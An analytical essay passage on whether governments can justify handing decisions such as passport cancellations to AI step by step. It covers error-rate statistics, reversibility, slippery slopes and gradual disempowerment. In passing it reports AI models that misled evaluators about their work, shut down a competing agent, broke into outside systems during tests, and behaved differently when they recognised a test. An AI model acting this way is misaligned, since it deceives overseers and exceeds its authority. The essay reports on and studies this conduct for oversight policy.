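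Critics reply that nobody elected the supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because the armed forces then cannot be sure the technology will work when they need it. A company could also use such control for worse purposes than Anthropic's, such as protecting a foreign market. The report on AI-enabled coups includes the leaders of AI companies among the possible plotters, which is a reason not to rely on them to guard against the others.

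Both sides have a point and may be closer than the lawsuits suggest. A company should be free to turn down a contract or state its conditions openly, and the government should not punish it for explaining a refusal. But the company should not secretly make its product fail, and the government should be free to buy elsewhere. Open conditions are a modest safeguard, because a limit that one company insists on achieves little if the next one drops it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from.

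OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, and Amodei has called for rules that cover all the leading American developers. Legislation would also protect the citizen in the passport example better than a contract would. She can rely in court on a statute that forbids automated cancellations. A similar term in the ministry's contract would benefit her too, but she may never see it, probably cannot enforce it, and could lose its protection when the ministry changes supplier.

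## Whether going step by step makes delegation easier to justify

A parliament can allow automated decisions in stages, instead of forbidding them or allowing all of them at once. It could let software summarise passport files this year, recommend outcomes next year, and go further only if the results are good. The classic defence of governing this way is "The Science of 'Muddling Through'", a 1959 article by the American political scientist Charles Lindblom. He thought that nobody knows enough to predict the effects of a large reform, so officials do better to change existing policy only slightly at a time. They have experience of similar changes, each new change tests their last prediction, and they can often correct a mistake quickly.

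Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. An early step does little harm.
2. Each step shows how well the system decides.
3. That evidence carries over to the next step.
4. The government can take a step back if it goes wrong.
5. A series of justified steps can therefore reach a degree of delegation that nobody could have justified at once.

The argument would be very useful to the ministry if it were sound, because the ministry today has far too little evidence to let a system cancel passports by itself.

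### How much harm an early step does

Early steps usually do little harm in total. If the ministry tries the system on 50 files and 4% of its recommendations are wrong, two people risk wrongly losing their passports, and an official may still catch both errors. A first step can even improve how an authority uses its power. Primerano (2026), in *The transition towards a model of administrative decision based on algorithms*, argues that an authority which writes its choices into an algorithm exercises its discretion in advance, and so makes that use more predictable and easier to check. This is plausible for fixed rules that people can read, but less so for a system that has learned its own rules.

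But a small total doesn't help the two people. The ministry also chooses whom to start with, and it has a reason to pick people who are unlikely to complain effectively, such as foreigners without a vote. Lindblom expected groups to object when a policy hurt them, and thought that nearly every important interest had a watchdog somewhere in the system, but suspected terrorists have very few.

In defence, even a first step can do enormous harm. A system authorised to fire at one target on one afternoon can shoot down an airliner. The number of cases in a trial is therefore a poor measure of its risk unless the worst possible outcome of each case is also limited.

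### What a run without errors proves

Suppose the ministry lets the system cancel passports and finds no errors in the first *n* cases. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the ministry can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. If the system errs at a rate *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a large *n*, that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the error rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no errors would be below 5%.

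Parliament might reasonably insist on fewer than one wrongful cancellation in 1,000. To show this, the ministry needs 3,000 cancellations without an error. If it cancels 400 passports a year, that takes seven and a half years. One error raises the requirement to about 4,700 cases, or almost twelve years.

After one year without errors, the ministry can say only that the error rate is probably below 0.75%, which still allows for three wrongful cancellations in the next 400 cases. With 4,000 cases a year, a year without errors would lower that limit to 0.075%, but this would still allow for three wrongful cancellations the following year.

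Supporters of delegation may object that the system only has to make fewer errors than officials do. That is a fairer standard, but testing it would not take much less time. If officials wrongly cancel 60 passports in every 1,000 cases and the system wrongly cancels 40, the ministry would need about 1,860 cases decided by each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 400 cases a year are split equally between officials and the system, this would take more than nine years.

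These calculations assume that somebody notices every error. In state-security cases, secrecy often prevents this. A citizen who does not know why she lost her passport cannot show that the reason was false, and nobody finds out what she would have done if she had kept it. If the ministry discovers only one wrongful cancellation in five, it needs 15,000 cases with no discovered error to support the same claim, which would take 37.5 years.

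Errors can escape notice even when the records are complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases where its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and weeks later it found a fourth incident there. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. A passport ministry would have far fewer records to search, but it would be looking for something less visible than a break-in.

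The rarest decisions have no past cases to provide a sample. No country has ever launched nuclear missiles at another, so a system that has to recognise such an attack cannot be trained or tested on real ones. With *n* at zero, the rule of three sets no limit on the error rate. False alarms like the one Petrov dealt with in 1983 supply a few examples of one kind of error. Exercises can supply thousands of simulated attacks, but they test the system only on situations the planners thought of. The 1983 alarm was caused by sunlight on clouds, which Petrov's superiors had not planned for.

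### Whether the evidence carries over

Even 3,000 cases without problems support taking the next step only if that step resembles the last one. The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror made this objection to Lindblom in 1964, arguing that small changes work well only while the results of present policy are broadly satisfactory and the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same.

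AI models change quickly. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates them, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In seven and a half years, the ministry would probably replace its model many times. It could keep the old model so that the evidence still applied, but that model would then be years out of date, and the supplier might stop maintaining it.

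The cases also change as a ministry delegates more. A careful ministry starts with the clearest files, such as those of people who have publicly announced that they are joining an armed group. Getting these right is little evidence that the system can judge harder cases, such as a woman who has made two unexplained trips. Recruits may also learn which travel patterns the system flags and avoid them, so it can become less accurate even if nobody alters it.

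Each step also removes some of the people whose checks made the previous step work. Suppose that at the second stage of the passport example, the system recommends 420 cancellations. Officials reject 20 that are wrong and cancel the other 400 passports, all correctly, so the ministry has a perfect record. If the ministry relies on that record and lets the system decide alone, the system will cancel all 420 passports, nearly 5% of them wrongly. To avoid this mistake, the ministry has to record what the system recommended as well as what officials decided.

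Finally, a language model may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work. METR's main disagreement was that evaluation awareness may have weakened the tests. A simple scoring formula cannot detect a test, so this problem concerns language models and agents. A trial in which their output has no effect could be misleading if they can detect this.

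### How far the evidence about current models goes

AI developers already use the reasoning behind gradual delegation when deciding whether a new model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that the new ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company lists two of the difficulties above as limitations of its argument: models may change suddenly as they grow larger, and they may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

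The older models' good record did not simply carry over to the new ones. Between February and August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, its model Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a competing agent.

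In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined whether the "low" rating was justified. Their best guess in October was that it was, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

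The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. The review also concerned catastrophic harm, and a model that poses no such danger can still make mistakes in individual cases, such as a decision about a citizen's passport.

Whether a low risk rating supports further delegation depends on the reason for it. If a model is safe because it cannot do much damage, its good behaviour is little evidence that a successor that can do more damage will also be safe. The government would then lack good evidence just when it wants to take a larger step. There would be more reason to expect the risk to stay low if it were low because of good training or reliable safeguards.

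Outside reviews also take time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on 5 November and covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, almost four months earlier. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. A ministry that waits for such a review may receive the findings on one model after it has moved to the next.

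### Whether a government can take a step back

On paper, a minister can end an experiment with a single signature. In practice, taking a power back requires people who can exercise it.

Suppose the ministry examines 2,000 files a year to reach its 400 cancellations. If each official handles 200 files, that takes ten officials. The ministry then hands the work to a system and stops recruiting. If 10% of the officials leave each year, about six remain after five years, and none of them has decided a case in that time. Skills can also disappear before the handover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over. Young lawyers who think software will soon assess security risks may never learn to do it, so the ministry could have trouble hiring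 even if it wanted to.

Dependence on a supplier can also make withdrawal harder. A ministry that buys its system may rely on one company for the software, the data format and the only engineers who understand it. Primerano discusses building systems in-house, as American agencies largely do, and adds that an administration needs staff with several kinds of expertise, not only computer specialists. Building in-house makes withdrawal easier, although a ministry can become just as attached to its own software.

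In *What AI and cyberocracy mean for democratic government*, Raieste (2026) thinks gradual drift threatens accountability more than any deliberate plan to weaken it. Governments centralise data, standardise platforms and automate decisions to save time or money. Each choice may be justifiable, but together they produce systems that are hard to oversee or reverse. Raieste is an executive at Nortal, which sells digital systems to governments, so this is a frank admission, though he proposes better-designed systems as the remedy.

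Court orders do not always restore the old arrangement either. South Africa's grants agency, for example, is still running its automated bank checks while the government appeals.

Governments tend to keep powers they adopted in an emergency. France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of November 2015 and ended it two years later, but only after parliament had put modified versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. Those provisions were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them and then made them permanent in 2021. An AI system that a ministry introduces during a wave of attacks could become permanent in the same way, and each extension would look like a small decision to keep something that already existed.

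### Slippery slopes

In "The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope" (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh argued that it is reasonable to ask whether a first step makes a worse one more likely, and he described several ways this happens. People often dismiss such warnings as a slippery slope fallacy, which is correct when the warning claims that the worse step must follow.

The simplest way one step makes the next easier to justify is by lowering its cost. A city that has already paid for street cameras to deter robbery can add face recognition cheaply. A ministry that has joined its databases to assess passports can extend the system to firearms licences for very little money. People who would have voted against the whole project because of its price no longer have that reason to oppose it.

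A law can also change what people consider acceptable. Some will think it acceptable for software to judge how dangerous a citizen is simply because the law already allows it. Others will appeal to equal treatment and ask why software should quickly decide on a suspect's firearms licence if an official takes three weeks to decide on her passport.

Volokh also described how people tolerate small changes because each seems too minor to be worth a fight. Suppose parliament allows any change that raises the number of wrongful cancellations by no more than 10%. Ten increases of 10% would take wrongful cancellations from 40 a year to about 104. Parliament would probably have rejected that increase if it had been proposed all at once. A ministry should therefore compare each proposal with the position before the first step, as well as with last year's.

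The argument still needs evidence in each case. North Rhine-Westphalia's police law is a fairly clear example, since its backers first defended data analysis by saying it involved no AI, and the state later allowed AI. But many countries have issued speeding fines automatically for decades without automating prison sentences. The mechanisms make further steps more likely, but voters and courts can still prevent them.

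### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry to whole societies. They argue that states, economies and cultures serve people reasonably well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because they depend on human labour and thought. A state needs taxes from its workers, soldiers who will obey, and officials to apply its laws. If AI does this work, the state depends less on its citizens and has less reason to look after them.

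They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can listen less to their citizens because they do not need their taxes. They also note that police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, a check that automation weakens. Governments nevertheless have strong incentives to automate. AI could make administration cheaper, rival states may adopt it first, and software does not take bribes or build its own power base. Elections might continue while politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

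This can happen without any AI system rebelling, and without any single step being a mistake by the standards of the people who take it. A government that delegates gradually, and checks only whether the next step improves on the present one, could therefore approve every step on the way. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to resist losing it in another, because companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence politics. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to them, and that this could even lead to human extinction. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it.

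Critics question whether the process would go so far without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms in this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It notes that such accounts combine uninterrupted technological progress with a gradual loss of human power. That combination needs defending, because people who notice they are losing power tend to react. They can vote, strike, sue or refuse to buy. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each of these reactions weakens as the state and the economy need people less.

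Another objection is that AI systems that served their users well would warn them in time. This would help, but a system that faithfully serves a minister may have no reason to warn the citizen. The comparison with oil also gives some grounds for hope. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably in part because it already had strong democratic institutions. If so, the order of the steps matters, and a country would be wise to set up courts, inspectors and rights of appeal for automated decisions before it needs them.

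A passport system on its own is a very small part of this scenario. The paper gives a reason to count how many decisions a state has already delegated, and a ministry that looked only at its own system would not make that count.

### Whether the end point needs its own justification

A government should not have to justify every remote possibility before it buys software. A tool that compares a new passport photograph with the old one does not commit anybody to cancelling passports automatically, so the ministry can justify it by its own effects. But if a step makes a further one considerably more likely, or makes it hard to go back, the ministry has to justify that consequence too. Training a system on past cancellations and closing the training course for officials would be such a step, even if an official still signed every letter.

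Whether small steps can justify the end point also depends on why it was unacceptable at the beginning. If parliament rejected automated cancellation because nobody knew how accurate the system was, careful trials could in theory remove the objection. If parliament objected in principle, because a citizen has a claim to a decision-maker who can understand her reply, even many accurate decisions would not by themselves answer the objection.

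Supporters can reply that experience sometimes rightly changes people's principles. People who have lived with an automated system for years may find that they do not miss having an official decide. Their agreement would count for a lot if they had a real alternative and knew how often the system was wrong, but for much less if they had merely given up objecting or if nobody had asked the people who lost their passports.

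In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about a much more distant end point. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some people at Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems (AI that far surpasses human intelligence). They reason that once AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people ought to prefer if statistics show the cars are safer.

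Critics told Axios that this is a slippery slope to giving up free will. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that nobody should be content with a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that offering a cure for cancer in return for losing all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

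Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted such a surrender. In his reply, printed in full in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compares government by AI to autocracy, which people have defended for millennia by saying that it makes better or faster decisions. Even if that were true, he writes, a society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He treats letting AI do a specific task, such as driving a car or designing a drug, as a separate question, and his views on it are mixed. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry finds these two questions increasingly hard to separate.

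They are especially hard to separate in government, because a state governs largely by making many specific decisions, such as cancelling one passport. If software made all of them, it would be doing much of the governing, even though nobody had voted to hand over the government. The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his statement in February that he expected people to want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend. A security service would say that many of its decisions are of this kind.

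The argument from results is strongest in cases like self-driving cars, which cover millions of kilometres and whose crashes everybody can see. A regulator can therefore establish a low accident rate fairly quickly, but the ministry cannot do the same with its 400 secret cases a year. Unlike a passenger who chooses to get into the car, the citizen does not choose to have the ministry assess her. Her complaint may also be about how much risk the state should tolerate, which accident statistics cannot settle.

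### What refusing would cost

Refusing to take any step can also do harm. If the system would make 40 wrongful cancellations where officials make 60, a ministry that waits ten years for proof harms people in the meantime, and nobody will hold an inquiry into mistakes that were already normal. In defence, a state that refuses to delegate decisions to AI may face an enemy that has done so. For this reason, Amodei has said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be needed to defend democracy, although his company refuses to let the Pentagon use its present models in them.

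Unofficial use is a more immediate problem. Officials with too many files and a chatbot on their phones will be tempted to use it whatever the rules say. The municipality of Ramat Gan had no policy of delegating decisions to AI when it sent a father an invented circular. A ministry that approves one tool for summaries, records its use and trains staff to check its output may delegate less in practice than a ministry that bans AI but does not check whether officials use it.

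Unofficial use is a good reason to permit some assistance and regulate it. It is a weaker reason to let a system decide, because an official who secretly relies on a chatbot is breaking rules that the ministry could enforce. Waiting also harms people only if the system would make better decisions than the officials. If it would make worse ones, delegating would harm people instead, and nobody knows before the trial which is the case.

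### Safeguards for a gradual approach

With parallel running, officials decide every case without seeing the system's output, and the ministry compares the two afterwards, so nobody loses a passport because of the system. Because officials and the system assess the same 400 cases, the comparison takes less than five years instead of more than nine. A panel would have to examine the cases on which they disagree, to establish which decision was right, and a sample of the others, because both may make the same mistake.

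Parallel running can show that a system is bad much faster than it can show that one is good. If 10% of the system's cancellations are wrong, it will make about 40 errors in the first year, and a competent panel should find enough of them to end the trial. Establishing that the error rate is very low takes years. The ministry can therefore use parallel running to reject systems, but it should be cautious about treating a pass as evidence of a very low error rate.

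An expiry date makes the government ask for permission to continue. The French powers show that parliaments may simply renew, but legislatures do sometimes let powers lapse. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, on which the United States based its mass collection of telephone records, was originally due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed it repeatedly and then let it lapse in March 2020. Parliament can realistically let an AI system's authority lapse only if officials can take over immediately. Otherwise it will have to choose between renewing the system and having nobody to decide passport cases.

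The ministry therefore has to retain people who can do the work. It could give officials a random fifth of its 2,000 files, which would take up the working time of two people. Two officials could not do the work of ten in a crisis, so the ministry could instead spread those 400 files among ten officials and give them other work for the rest of the year. Each would decide about 40 files and stay in practice, at roughly the same cost. The ministry could also use the random fifth to compare the system with people on the same kind of file every year. It could test the arrangement by switching the system off for two weeks each year.

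Stop conditions are results, set in advance, that will end the experiment. Suppose parliament accepts an error rate of 1%, which means about four wrongful cancellations a year, and requires the ministry to return all decisions to officials if it finds nine or more in a year. This rule would stop a system that met the standard in about 2% of years, by chance, and one that erred three times as often in about 85%. But if the ministry discovers only a third of the errors, the worse system also appears to make about four a year, and the rule will hardly ever stop it. The limit therefore works only if the ministry searches thoroughly for errors, so parliament should also stop the system if the ministry fails to carry out that search. If the model is replaced, the ministry should return to parallel running, much as the Pentagon's directive requires a new review after a substantial change to a weapon's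 algorithm.

Those who want to continue should not be able to rewrite the conditions for continuing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on how it handles dangerous capabilities, used to commit the company to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. The current version drops the company's unilateral commitments of this kind. Nathan Calvin objects to this in an exchange reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the new policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time.

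Flexibility has advantages, since a limit that made sense for one model may be pointless for the next. But Anthropic's research shows how hard it is to stop at a limit that nobody has set. The company reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times. Amodei accepts that it would not be safe for Claude to build new frontier models entirely by itself, but he has not said where between those two points the limit should be.

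Parliament can write the stop condition into statute and let an independent inspector decide whether the ministry has met it, an option a company doesn't have. The system's authority should then end automatically unless parliament votes to restore it. A minister who had to order the stop would be admitting a mistake, and might already have dismissed the officials the system replaced.
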